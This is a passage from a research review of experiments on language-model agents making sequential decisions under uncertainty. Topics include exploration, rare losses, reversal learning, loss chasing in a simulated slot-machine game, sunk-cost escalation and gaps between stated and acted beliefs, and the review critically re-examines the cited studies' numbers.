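*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in five frontier models, including GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5. The models proposed batches of experiments, such as new combinations of ingredients for a chemical reaction, and received the recorded results. Their reasoning mentioned exploration 92% of the time, but their proposals stayed close to combinations already in the prompt, and reasoning strengthened this tendency. The strength of a model's stated intent to explore was unrelated to how new its proposals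 were.

Akke and colleagues think the models tried to follow their own plans to explore but were bad at finding informative proposals. A tool that supplied uncertainty estimates helped somewhat, and removing past results from the prompt restored exploration. However, removing the history is not much of a remedy for hidden losses, because the history also contains the losses.

The older failures persist, but they now depend more on the task. Recent reasoning models can usually try a handful of neutrally named options and pick the best when the results are clear. They are less reliable when early results mislead, when option names suggest an answer, or when the search space is large. None of these experiments includes the strongest models of late 2026. A few hundred runs of a noisy two-option game would show whether those models still have suffix failures.

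### Rare losses in decisions from experience

An agent that explores enough to see a rare loss can still give it too little weight. When people learn payoffs by choosing repeatedly, which psychologists call making decisions from experience, they tend to choose as if rare events were less likely than they are. When they read a description of the odds instead, they often give rare events too much weight.

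Relying on a few recent results would produce this pattern. If a loss comes on one draw in ten, a player who considers only the last five draws will see no loss about 59% of the time, so the option will usually look free of losses.

Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, compared GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash with people over 100 choices. The safe option always paid 0. The risky option paid 1 with 90% probability and lost 10 otherwise, averaging −0.1. After every choice, the player saw what both options would have paid, so exploring was unnecessary. People still took the risky option 71% of the time. The models took it 74% to 90% of the time, depending on the model and how the prompt presented the history.

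The models seemed to make their choices differently from people. Immediately after a loss of 10, nearly all the models avoided the risky option, but most returned to it one round later. A rule that picks whichever option had the better outcome in the previous round matched 81% to 98% of the models' choices, compared with 67% of people's. People were most willing to take the risk three rounds after a loss, then gradually became more cautious again, as if they felt another loss was due.

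Like the Iowa patients, the models avoided the losing option only briefly, so their high lose-shift rate is poor evidence of learning. Showing a model the full history does not guarantee better choices. GPT-4o mini took the risky option 90% of the time in a version of the task that gave it a complete list of past results.

Newer reasoning models seem to weigh rare outcomes much better. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) tested 20 models and 360 people on choices between two gambles, either stating the odds or listing 20 or 100 past outcomes. Reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 made choices close to those that maximise expected payoff, and their choices changed only modestly when they saw lists instead of odds. The choices of conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 changed a great deal. Comparisons between related open models suggest that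 training in mathematical reasoning accounts for most of the difference.

The experiment used only three basic pairs of gambles, and the researchers supplied the lists of outcomes, so the models never had to decide what to sample or when to stop. A model that correctly values an option from 100 listed outcomes could still settle on the 100 option after two cards, before seeing any loss. The agents in Horowitz and Plonsky had all the outcomes in front of them and still chose badly. To avoid a rare loss, an agent has to keep sampling until it sees one and then remember it for more than one round.

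## Do language models change course when outcomes turn against them?

The payoffs in the Iowa Gambling Task usually stay fixed, so a player who has worked out which decks are good can stop learning. Many real options change over time. For example, a supplier that has been reliable for a year may start to send faulty parts, and a buyer who trusts its record may stay too long. Maia and McClelland suspected that the Iowa patients had trouble with this kind of reversal, and psychologists have tests that isolate that difficulty.

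### A game in which the better option keeps changing

Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty*, gave one of these tests to DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2. On each of 250 trials, the model chose planet E or planet V and either gained or lost 100 gold coins. A hidden state set the odds. In one state E won 80% of the time and V 20%, in another these odds were swapped, and in the third both planets won half the time. The prompt included every earlier choice and result, along with a warning that the better planet might change several times and that even the better planet would sometimes lose. The model had to answer with a single letter, so it could not reason in writing.

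The state changed once the model had picked the better planet in at least seven of its last ten choices, or after 16 trials otherwise. In the even state, the previously worse planet counted as the better one for this rule. The three states came in a repeating order under the fixed schedule, while under the random schedule the next state was equally likely to be either of the other two. Each model played 200 games under each schedule.

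In the table, perseveration is the number of times in a row that a player chose the formerly better planet after a change. Regret covers up to 20 trials after each change and counts each wrong choice as 60 coins.

| Player | Schedule | Lose-shift rate | Perseveration | Regret after a change | Total wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Fixed | 3.5% | 19.6 | 812 | 84.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Random | 3.8% | 27.4 | 460 | 117.6 |
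| Gemini 3 Flash | Fixed | 23.5% | 7.2 | 403 | 126.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Random | 21.0% | 10.1 | 317 | 136.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | Fixed | 24.1% | 7.3 | 459 | 120.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | Random | 20.9% | 10.9 | 369 | 131.1 |
| People | – | 49.5% | 2.9 | 354 | 137.4 |

Gemini, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek each repeated their choice more than 93% of the time after a win. After a loss, people switched about half the time, Gemini and GPT-5.2 less than a quarter of the time, and DeepSeek hardly ever. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models under-react to losses and adapt rigidly.

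DeepSeek played badly, winning fewer trials under both schedules than the 125 that flipping a coin would win on average. Its average of 84 under the fixed schedule is also hard to explain, even if it never switched keys. By our calculation, a player who pressed the same key 250 times would win roughly 100 to 115 trials on average, depending on the key and on exactly how the game applied its rule for changing state.

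### How much one loss should count

For Gemini and GPT-5.2, a low lose-shift rate is not an error in itself, because the better planet loses one time in five. Suppose, ignoring the even state, that a player is 90% sure E is the better planet. A loss is four times as likely from the worse planet, so one loss on E lowers the odds in its favour from 9:1 to 9:4, a probability of 69%, and E is still the better choice. A second loss in a row lowers the odds to 9:16, or 36%, and the player should switch.

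The states in this game are short, however, so each loss is more informative than the simple calculation suggests. We estimate that a player who switched after every loss (a lose-shift rate of 100%) would win 145 to 150 trials, and that a player who switched only after two losses in a row (a rate of about 30%) would do about as well. The lose-shift rate is therefore a poor measure of how well someone is playing, unless it is close to zero.

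Both of these simple rules would beat every player in the table, including the people. Gemini and GPT-5.2 adapted, but too slowly for this game. Under the fixed schedule, they made about seven or eight wrong choices after each change, and the state changed again soon after they found the better planet. They ended up winning about as often as they would have by flipping a coin.

The perseveration figures need a similar correction because they count some correct decisions to stay as perseveration. All three models persevered more under the random schedule but had less regret, and Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that unpredictable changes made the models more rigid. Under that schedule, however, the game can go from a state in which E is better to the even state and back again, so one time in four the better planet is the same as it was before, and staying with it is correct. The count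 also seems to continue into later states, since no state lasts more than 16 trials and DeepSeek's averages are 19.6 and 27.4.

The human data come from *Test–retest reliability of reinforcement learning parameters* (Schaaf, Weidinger and colleagues, 2023). The game had the same odds, rule for changing state and number of trials as the models' game, and nearly the same warnings. People played for small amounts of money and apparently had to remember earlier results, whereas the models could read them in the prompt. The description of the human game does not specify the order of the states, so it is unclear which schedule makes the fairer comparison. Gemini had almost as many wins as people and less regret under the random schedule, but 11 fewer wins than people under the fixed one.

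The human sample was also selective. Schaaf and colleagues kept 47 of the 154 people who completed the first session, leaving out those who did not return five weeks later and those who chose the better option less than 55% of the time. The 55% cutoff would have excluded DeepSeek. If the human row in the table is based on those 47 people, it describes fairly good players, while the model rows include every game.

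Other reversal tests give mixed results. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) examines Centaur, a language model trained on people's choices in psychology experiments. When the better of two options changed after 50 trials, Centaur shifted only weakly on average, and in some runs it kept choosing the old option to the end.

Li and colleagues also gave their five models the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the sorting rule changes without notice. Four of the five made more perseverative errors (following the old rule) than other errors, whereas people made fewer. This is weaker evidence of rigidity than it sounds, because even a perfect player will follow the old rule at least once after each change, so a player who makes no other mistakes will have only perseverative errors.

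### Separate learning rates for gains and losses

A player may be slow to leave a failing option because losses change its estimate of that option too little. To measure this, Wang and colleagues fitted a model in which each planet has a value $Q$, and each result $r$ (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss) moves the value of the chosen planet part of the way towards that result:

$$Q_{\text{new}} = Q + \eta\,(r - Q).$$

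The learning rate $\eta$ can differ after wins and losses. Suppose a planet has a value of 0.5 and then produces a loss. Its value falls to 0.46 with DeepSeek's post-loss learning rate of 0.026, to 0.11 with Gemini's rate of 0.26, and to −0.63 with the human rate of 0.755.

They also fitted a second version, in which each result moves the value of the unchosen planet in the opposite direction. The table shows the estimates from both versions, using the fixed schedule for the language models.

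| Player | Gains, first version | Losses, first version | Gains, second version | Losses, second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.42 | 0.03 | 0.47 | 0.02 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| People | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.50 |

DeepSeek largely neglects losses in both versions. Gemini learns equally from gains and losses in the first version but more than twice as much from gains in the second, so whether it has a bias depends on the equations. In the first version, Gemini's persistence is attributed to a strong tendency to pick whichever planet has the higher value, even when the difference is small.

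Wang and colleagues suggest that lowering the value of the unchosen planet after each win can make a player rigid, because the player has to undo this before switching. *Sample size matters when estimating test–retest reliability of behaviour* argues instead that, in reversal games in general, updating both values can help a player respond to a change faster. Only one of the two options can be best at a time, so a loss on one is evidence for the other.

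The human estimates are also less reliable than they look in the table. In data from Schaaf and colleagues, people's learning rates for gains in one session were unrelated to their rates five weeks later, under the fitting method most similar to the one Wang and colleagues used. For losses, the correlation between the two sessions was 0.56.

An earlier paper, *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters* (Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues, 2024), found a much larger asymmetry in an older model, Anthropic's Claude 1.3. The model chose between pairs of slot machines that paid either 50 cents or nothing. Its estimated learning rate was 0.87 when a result was better than expected and 0.10 when it was worse. People show the same bias in this task, but less strongly.

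The asymmetry disappeared when the prompt attributed the choices to someone else. When Claude also saw what the machine it had not chosen would have paid, it learned more from bad news than from good news about that machine. So Claude gave more weight to results that supported its own choices, which is unhelpful for an agent that has to trace a loss to its own decision.

Rates like these would lead to losses with the 100 option. Suppose a player values that option at 100 and then incurs the 1,250 penalty, for a net result of −1,150. With a rate of 0.10 for bad surprises, the value falls by 125 to −25, low enough for the player to switch to the 50 option. But one more draw that pays 100 raises the value to 84, and the 100 option looks better again. With a rate of 0.3 for both kinds of surprise, the value would fall to −275, and the player would need six gains before preferring the option again.

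The bias may still be a good strategy in the task where Schubert and colleagues found it. They trained idealised learners to earn as much as possible on such tasks, and these learners developed the same bias. But all wins in those tasks were the same size, and so were all losses, so the learners never faced a single loss that outweighed many gains.

### Tools that stop working

*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) tested newer models on a more practical task. Agents had three groups of scheduling tools that did the same job under different names. Only one group was reliable at a time, and the reliable group could change without notice during a 90-turn session. The agents had to use the results of their tool calls to work out which group was currently reliable.

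The table shows how often agents completed the task after the second point at which a change could occur. Before that point, group A had been reliable first, then group B.

| Model | B stays reliable | A becomes reliable again | C becomes reliable for the first time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 100% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94% | 75% | 66% |
| MiMo-v2.5 | 100% | 99% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 74% | 39% |

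All four models did worst when they had to adopt a group of tools that had never worked. This resembles the exploration failures in bandit tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro tended to commit to one group early and stay with it whether or not it worked. GPT-5.5 avoided most failures by calling several groups in the same turn. This protects against a change, but many of its calls went to tools that did not work.

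Ye then added an instruction to reuse the tool that had worked most recently and to switch groups after a failure. Accuracy in this test is the share of calls that went to the reliable group in each period, multiplied across the periods of a session. It rose from 0.14 to 0.86 for GPT-5.5 and from 0.38 to 0.74 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It rose only a little for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (0.25 to 0.32) and hardly changed for MiMo-v2.5 (0.13 to 0.15). The two stronger models could evidently change course after a failure, but did not do so consistently unless told to. The instruction would not help in every task, since it would also make an agent leave deck D after every penalty.

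### Chasing losses on a slot machine

A player can also respond to a loss by trying to win the money back. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025, since revised and extended) tested six language models for this behavior. Each model started with $100 and could bet on a slot machine or stop. The machine paid three times the bet 30% of the time, so the player lost 10% of each bet on average. Each model played 1,600 games in which every bet was $10 and 1,600 in which it could bet between $5 and $100, across 32 versions of the prompt.

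| Model | Bankrupt, fixed bets | Bankrupt, variable bets | Average total bet, fixed | Average total bet, variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.0% | 21.3% | $18 | $128 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.0% | 6.3% | $26 | $82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% | $58 | $177 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.0% | 20.5% | $51 | $483 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4% | 72.3% | $90 | $570 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 5.4% | $38 | $182 |

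Part of this difference arises because larger bets can bankrupt a player sooner. A player with $100 must lose at least ten $10 bets to go bankrupt, but could lose everything on a single $100 bet. Lee and colleagues therefore ran further games in which the fixed bet equalled the maximum variable bet. Averaged over three models, the bankruptcy rate was still higher with variable betting at all four maximums, by 7 to 45 percentage points.

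Another experiment gave Llama 3.1 8B increasing control over its bets. The model went bankrupt in 2% of games when the game set every bet at $70, and in 5% when it chose its own bet once and had to keep it. When it could choose a new bet each round, it went bankrupt in 85% of games, even though its average bet was $31. In those games, it always bet again after its first loss and played about 16 rounds, compared with one or two under the stricter rules.

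Llama's main problem in this experiment was that it kept playing, rather than the ever larger bets that "loss chasing" suggests. Being free to choose a new bet also made it easier to continue. After losing $70 under the strictest rule, the model could only bet its remaining $30 or stop, whereas with free choice it could bet $5.

Across the six models, the share of the balance they bet rose after a loss by an average of 58% with variable bets. With fixed bets, it rose by 10%, only because the balance had fallen.

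In their written reasons, five of the six models also used phrases about recovering losses or winning money back more often with variable bets. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, wrote that "even occasional wins can quickly recover losses". But Lee and colleagues counted keywords, which cannot distinguish a plan to chase losses from a warning against it, and people did not check the results. One of their own examples, from GPT-4.1-mini, mentions the temptation to bet more to recover losses and then warns that this could use up the money.

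Every bet in this game loses money on average, so the best decision is to stop before the first round. A model can calculate this if its prompt gives the odds. Otherwise, it has almost no chance of learning it from the results, because outcomes vary so much that it would need about 750 rounds to distinguish an average loss of 10% from breaking even, and the longest games averaged 28. The experiment therefore tests whether a model stops, but provides little evidence about whether it can discover a hidden loss.

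In another experiment, Lee and colleagues told the models that the game had a negative expected value and that stopping at once was best. This helped most of the models that had a problem with bankruptcy. With variable bets, bankruptcies fell from 32% to 2% of games for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 15% to zero for Gemma 2 9B. Llama 3.1 8B still went bankrupt in 47% of games, down from 82%. All six models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so these rates probably do not apply to current agents.

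### Putting more money into a failing project

People often invest more in a failing project because they have already spent money on it, especially if they chose it themselves. Psychologists call this escalation of commitment, and the mistake of counting money that is already gone is the sunk-cost fallacy. Two studies seem to have conflicting results on whether language models do the same.

*Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) adapted a classic 1970s experiment for OpenAI's o4-mini. The model played a financial executive who invested $10 million in one of two company divisions, learned how that division performed over the next five years, and then divided another $20 million between the two. In a comparison condition, a predecessor had made the first investment.

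When the first investment in a division had gone badly, o4-mini gave that division slightly less money if it had made the choice itself (an average of $4.65 million) than if it had not ($5.18 million). When the investment had gone well, it gave $14.41 million if it had made the choice and $14.19 million if it had not. In the original experiment, people gave the most money when they were responsible for an investment that had gone badly.

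Two further experiments produced very different results. Two copies of o4-mini escalated in 99.2% of 251 runs when they discussed the second investment as equals, but in 46.2% of 249 runs when one made the decision and the other only advised. In the last experiment, the model played an executive who had supported a declining division for over twenty years, and it gave that division an average of 69% of a $50 million budget.

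Neither experiment can show that the group or the pressure caused the escalation. The discussion experiment did not test one model alone on the same decision under the same scoring rule. Some of its figures also conflict. The average shares for one division are 46.2% and 99.2% in the two conditions, which would give an overall average of about 73%, but Barkett and colleagues report 48.7%.

The pressure experiment had no control condition without the pressure. Its prompt also described the executive as having stock options tied to the failing division, a threatened job, a divorce and a child's college fees. A person in that position might support the division out of self-interest rather than the sunk-cost fallacy. The model also only read about the earlier decisions instead of making them itself.

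Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, found no sunk-cost effect in gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. A model may reproduce the known result of a famous experiment because it read about the experiment in training. To account for this contamination, Bose varied whether the prompt named the effect or presented an ordinary task, and whether it used the textbook story or an invented one. Bose also varied the personality that the prompt assigned to the model, which made 12 conditions in all.

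This precaution matters because, in the same study, gpt-oss-120B never went along with a group's obviously wrong answer in an ordinary task, but did so 83% of the time when the prompt named the famous conformity experiment that the task came from. Naming the experiment made no difference for sunk costs. Mentioning past spending had no effect on how often the model continued a project in nine of the 12 conditions, and changed the rate by less than two percentage points in the other three, compared with about 35 points for people.

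The null result may partly reflect easy questions. The stories said that the project had poor prospects and that abandoning it would be more cost-effective. If a model nearly always abandons such a project, any effect of past spending is hard to detect. Counting choices can also miss an effect. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026), a decision model called Jev rejected further investment in all 2,000 of its answers, but the probability it gave to investing rose from 1% to 6–7% when the story mentioned earlier spending, and from zero to about 9% in an edited version of the story.

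The two main studies agree where their designs overlap. A model deciding alone that sees clear evidence of failure usually directs money elsewhere, whether or not it made the first choice. High escalation rates come only from the experiments with peer discussion or heavy personal pressure. These conditions may well matter, but to find out, an experimenter would have to vary them one at a time and test more than one model.

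Both studies also told the model how the project was doing, but an agent with hidden losses has to work this out for itself, often over a long simulated job. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) comes somewhat closer to this situation, with a game in which players fill fishing nets with sea creatures and one goal gradually becomes worse than another. People tend to stay with their goal long after they should have changed it. Most of the language models differed from people in how strongly they held on to a goal, some more than others.

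## Can an agent state the right course and still not take it?

Three of the Iowa patients could describe the bad decks correctly and still kept drawing from them. Language agents sometimes do something similar, but it is hard to say how often because researchers have counted very different things as "knowing". In some of the best-known examples, the agent never states a recommendation.

### How to measure a knowing-doing gap

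An experimenter needs the same agent in the same state, the action that it states is best, and the action that it takes. If $s_t$ is the stated action at decision $t$ and $a_t$ is the chosen one, the gap is

$$\text{gap} = \Pr(a_t \neq s_t \mid s_t \text{ is correct}).$$

Suppose an agent correctly says at twenty decisions that it should draw from the 50 option, but draws from the 100 option at five of them. The gap between its stated and actual choices is 25%. The agent has to be asked which option it should choose now, not which is best overall, because an agent that is still exploring may deliberately choose an option it doesn't think is best.

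Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so an agent's choice can differ from its stated answer by chance. An agent that names the 50 option 80% of the time, and independently chooses it 80% of the time, has a gap of 20% by this formula. Asking the same question twice gives a baseline for this chance disagreement. This agent's second answer would also differ from a correct first answer 20% of the time, so chance would explain the whole gap.

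The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term more loosely, applying it to a model that writes a correct algorithm but makes mistakes when it carries out the steps itself. Running the algorithm as code solves that problem. This failure is different from knowing the best action and not taking it, because an agent that cannot work out the answer does not yet know which action is best.

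### Correct calculations and greedy choices

Schmied and colleagues measured the gap in the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, using 64 bandit games of 50 choices each. At every choice, they prompted the model to write down the UCB rule, compute a score for each button and act on the scores. They counted the reasoning as correct if the model gave its highest score to the right button, even if its arithmetic was slightly off.

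According to the paper's introduction, the model's reasoning was correct 87% of the time, but in 64% of those cases it then took the greedy action, meaning the highest-scoring button among those it had already tried. The results section gives 58% greedy and 21% optimal actions, and an appendix gives 89% correct reasoning. The numbers nearly agree if the 58% and 21% are shares of all choices, since 58 is about 67% of 87. Whether they are shares of all choices or only of those with correct reasoning, the model followed a correct calculation no more than about a quarter of the time.

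Under the scoring rules, every greedy choice in this result is the same error of declining to press an untried button. UCB gives an untried button an infinite score, so the optimal choice is an untried button while any remain. Once the model has tried every button, the highest-scoring tried button is also UCB's choice, and the researchers count it as optimal rather than greedy. A model that avoids one button for a whole game can repeat the error dozens of times.

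In the paper's example answer, the model had pressed blue four times, green seven times and the other buttons never. It gave blue a score of 1.17, green 1.47 and the others infinity, and noted that it would explore those later. It then wrote that green had the highest score, and pressed green. The calculation was right, but the conclusion contradicted it. Under the definition above, this is not a knowing-doing gap, because the agent pressed the button it had recommended. Schmied and colleagues do not separate such cases from those in which the model names the right button and presses another.

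Reinforcement learning lowered regret and increased exploration, which the researchers describe as narrowing the knowing-doing gap. But they trained only the two smaller versions of Gemma 2 and measured the gap only in the largest. The training may only have made the models more willing to try new buttons. All three models date from 2024 and are small by current standards, so the percentages are a poor guide to what agents do now.

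*PaperGuide* (2026) reports a similar test with three buttons and two 7-billion-parameter models. Qwen2.5-7B reasoned correctly for only 13.7% of its choices, and picked the right button in 42% of those cases. A version trained to read scientific papers reasoned correctly for 16.5% of its choices, and picked the right button in 50% of those cases. Random choice would be right a third of the time, so both models gained something from correct reasoning. But they reasoned correctly so rarely that acting on that reasoning more often would have helped them very little.

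### Beliefs and moves in a grid world

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked inside individual decisions by gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. The model had to fetch a key, pass a locked door and reach a goal in a 9-by-9 grid drawn in text. It saw the whole grid before each move but none of its earlier moves, so the task involved no learning from results.

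The researchers estimated the model's beliefs in two ways. They asked it separate questions about the same grid, such as whether the cell to its left was a wall. They also trained probes, small classifiers that predict a fact from the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). On grid states held back from training, the probes' predictions of whether the model had the key were 100% accurate before it reasoned and about 89% accurate afterwards. Their accuracy in predicting its exact position fell from 35% to 13%.

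To estimate how the model valued different states, the researchers used inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from choices to the values that would make those choices reasonable. If the model usually moves towards the key, for example, states near the key get higher values. The belief-action gap is then the value lost by the chosen move $a$, averaged over the positions that the probes consider possible:

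$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}[g(\text{next state after } a')] - \mathbb{E}[g(\text{next state after } a)],$$

where $g$ is the estimated value of a state. If the best move leads to an expected value of 2.0 and the chosen one to 1.5, the gap is 0.5.

On average, the gap fell from 0.47 before reasoning to 0.27 after it, even though the probes' estimates of the position had become less certain. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can make actions more consistent with beliefs without making the beliefs more precise. However, the estimated values predicted only 29% of the model's moves before reasoning and 45% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves. Some of the measured gap may therefore come from error in those values.

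The clearest examples don't depend on estimated values. In three decisions, the model chose to walk into a wall, although it correctly said the way was blocked when asked separately. The researchers picked these cases because they were failures, so the cases show that such errors happen but not how often.

### When the decision becomes fixed

Okcu and colleagues also interrupted the reasoning at up to 80 points per decision and made the model choose a move immediately. The chosen move changed six times per decision on average. In the median decision, it stopped changing 49% of the way through the reasoning.

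In 753 decisions, the researchers could identify a sentence in which the model committed to its final move. In all but one, the model's preference had settled before that sentence, by a median of 523 tokens (words or parts of words). Part of this lead comes from how the researchers defined the two events. They counted a preference as settled from the first point after which it never changed, which can only be identified in hindsight. A model that leans towards one move from the start and happens to end there will therefore seem to have decided very early. Before any reasoning, this model did lean towards moving right, and decisions that ended in that move settled earliest.

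In only 14 of the model's 682 changes of preference, its answers about its surroundings went from wrong to right or from right to wrong. In 66 of the 161 switches from a good move to a worse one, all six of its answers were correct.

The researchers then combined the grid from one decision with the opening part of the reasoning from another decision that had ended in a different move. The model gave the move from the borrowed reasoning an average probability of 60% to 67%, and the move that belonged to the actual grid only 13% to 17%. Even the first tenth of the borrowed reasoning had this effect. The borrowed text also described a different situation, so the model may have acted on wrong information about its position.

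A simpler intervention avoids that problem. The researchers added one sentence saying that the model's second-choice move was correct. This sentence changed the model's preference every time when the model had given its eventual move a probability below 70%, and 62.5% of the time when that probability was 95% or above. A neutral sentence changed the preference in only about 10% of cases overall. Direct edits to the activations worked much less well. One type of edit produced the intended move 3.6% of the time, the same as a random edit of equal size.

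It seems unlikely that a model would often write a clear recommendation and contradict it in the next line. A contradiction is more plausible when the recommendation is vague, appears far back in the context, or is only implied by a calculation from which the model never drew a conclusion.

### Does stated knowledge control the choice?

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) reports a gap that looks much larger. Three open models played a repeated game against an opponent who chose between two actions with fixed probabilities. Probes recovered an estimate of those probabilities from the models' activations. The best reply to that estimate would have had a higher payoff than the model's own play in about 95% of games.

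The models had to answer with a single letter, so they could not work out the best reply in writing. A simple predictor that saw only the information in the prompt estimated the opponent's strategy nearly as well as the probes did. "Knowing" the strategy may therefore mean little more than having the opponent's past moves in the prompt. The models used those moves badly, but there is no sign that they had found the best reply and ignored it. Adding the probes' estimates to the prompt changed the models' actions but did not consistently raise their payoffs.

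*Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (Jia, 2026) tests action control by altering the written record a model sees. Each record contained information such as a reason, a memory or a veto, and the model had to choose one of six actions. GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3 Max chose the prescribed action every time when they saw either the full record or only the decisive entry. Without that entry, their accuracy was at most 21%. When Jia replaced that entry with the decisive entry from another case, GPT-5.4 mini followed the wrong entry 96% of the time and Qwen3 Max 53%.

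These models clearly acted on the record's contents, but the decisive entry named the action to take. Following it is much easier than acting on a lesson such as "the penalties on this deck outweigh its gains". Jia's method is still useful for agents that write notes to themselves and then buy the same stock as before, because an evaluator can remove or swap a note and see whether the next purchase changes.

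The most capable models look more consistent. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked nine models 16 questions about each of 500 cases involving kidney disease screening, a game of hidden roles, or forecasts of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision. In the best models, one stated probability predicted the other answers more than 90% as well as all the remaining answers combined. Weaker models often changed their decisions when the researchers reworded a problem, for instance by presenting it as a bet.

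This is good evidence that a current model's statements can predict its choices, and it gives reason to doubt that newer models share the gap found in Gemma 2. But each decision was separate, with no run of gains beforehand to bias the model towards the worse option, so the experiment cannot show what newer models do after eight draws at +100.

### A written warning and an added emotion signal

*The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge* is the most literal attempt to recreate the Iowa patients' problem in a language model. Jared Glover gave the one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 a choice between a blue path, where earlier travellers had suffered injuries and delays, and a red path, where they had arrived safely. Some prompts included this history as a written warning. In some runs, Glover also added an emotion signal to the model's activations. This signal was a pattern recorded earlier, while the model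 processed an emotional experience.

The model chose the red path 20% of the time with neither the signal nor the warning, 22% with the signal alone, 52% with the warning alone and 80% with both. Each percentage is based on 40 valid answers. Glover compares the model that had only the warning to the patients, who had the knowledge without the emotional signal.

The averages hide a strong bias, since this model preferred both blue and whichever path came first. When the blue path came first, the model chose well 10% of the time with the warning alone and 70% with both the warning and the signal. When the red path came first, we calculate that these figures were about 95% and 90%. The signal therefore helped only when both biases worked against the warning. A random signal of the same strength might also have weakened those biases, and none of the four conditions tests this. At the strength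 used, about half of the model's answers turned into unrelated stories.

The experiment does not test learning over trials. The model drew no cards, received no feedback, and was warned of what a player of the card task has to discover. It had difficulty because it favoured a colour and a position, whereas the patients returned to decks that had paid them well and then cost them more. The results suggest that changing a very small model's activations can make it more likely to follow a warning, which is limited support for the analogy with the patients.

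### Rival explanations of a gap

An agent may recite general advice that has little to do with its own results. This could explain part of Schmied and colleagues' result, because the infinite score for an untried button is a textbook fact that a model can write without looking at any rewards. The version of the card task in which a smaller penalty makes deck B the best deck would reveal such an agent, because it would still warn against deck B. Ignoring that warning would not be a mistake.

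The agent may instead be acting out of habit, choosing an option that is repeated often in its context or a letter it favours. Sobotka and colleagues found that their models consistently favoured certain action letters. Repetition is a less likely cause in the largest Gemma 2 model, which showed little frequency bias. To test this, an experimenter could replace the list of draws with a tally that contains the same evidence, or swap the labels. If habit causes the gap, the agent's choices should change while its stated recommendation stays the same.

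The agent may also choose an action first and write its justification afterwards. If so, removing or reversing the statement before the agent acts should not change the action. The added sentences in the grid world did change the agent's actions, so written text sometimes affects the choice. The final recommendation might still come after the choice, since the model's preference usually settled before the model announced it. To test this, an experimenter would have to change the recommendation but keep the earlier reasoning.

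An agent can also know that something is wrong but judge that acting on it isn't worthwhile. In *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026), a study of cancer treatment decisions, models sometimes had the relevant knowledge but did not commit to a decision. This gap between knowing and committing ranged from 3.1% to 9.1% and was largest in the most cautious models. The model with the smallest gap committed more readily, but often to the wrong treatment, so a small gap is not necessarily a good sign.

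Deb and Krishnan show that the costs of acting can easily confuse a measurement. Four recent models managed an importer's stock for 26 simulated weeks and named 84% to 88% of the hidden disruptions. They ran out of stock in 24% to 34% of the weeks when they had correctly named a disruption, but in only 11% to 19% of the disrupted weeks that they had failed to diagnose, probably because severe disruptions are both easier to notice and harder to withstand. Some models also spent too much on protection, which prevents empty shelves but is still a bad response.

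An agent can also name a disruption without stating the best order. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly reported a blocked port, then ordered nothing because it counted all 104 units in transit as usable supply, including those stuck behind the blockage. Its order matched its stated reasoning, but it drew the wrong conclusion from the diagnosis. To test whether switching costs explain a gap between the action an agent calls best and the one it takes, an experimenter could ask for the best action with all costs included, then make switching free. If switching costs caused the gap, it should disappear.

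Finally, asking an agent what it recommends may change what it does. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (2025) reports that some Llama models behaved more consistently with their stated beliefs when the prompt included those beliefs. Asking for a recommendation just before the agent acts could therefore hide a gap between its recommendations and its actions that exists when nobody asks, which is another reason to include runs without questions.

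With a language agent, unlike a patient, the experimenter can copy the whole conversation, ask the question in one copy and let the other act undisturbed. Okcu and colleagues warn that a separate question may bring out information that the original decision never used. In two models that Smolin and Wilder examined, about half of the variation in stated probabilities for the same case came from differences in the reasoning that the model wrote first. Two copies that reason separately can therefore disagree even if the agent acts on what it knows, so the experimenter should make the copy after the agent has finished reasoning and before it acts.

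## What happens when losses are delayed or unrecorded in simulated businesses?

A card player sees each penalty as soon as the card turns over, but a wholesaler that delivers too few onions may lose a restaurant's business three weeks later, when the falling orders could have many other causes. Several research groups have built simulated businesses with delayed losses like this. The most detailed is SMB Bench, in which Bansal and colleagues tested 16 recent models and compared what the agents wrote with what they bought.

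### The buying job in SMB Bench

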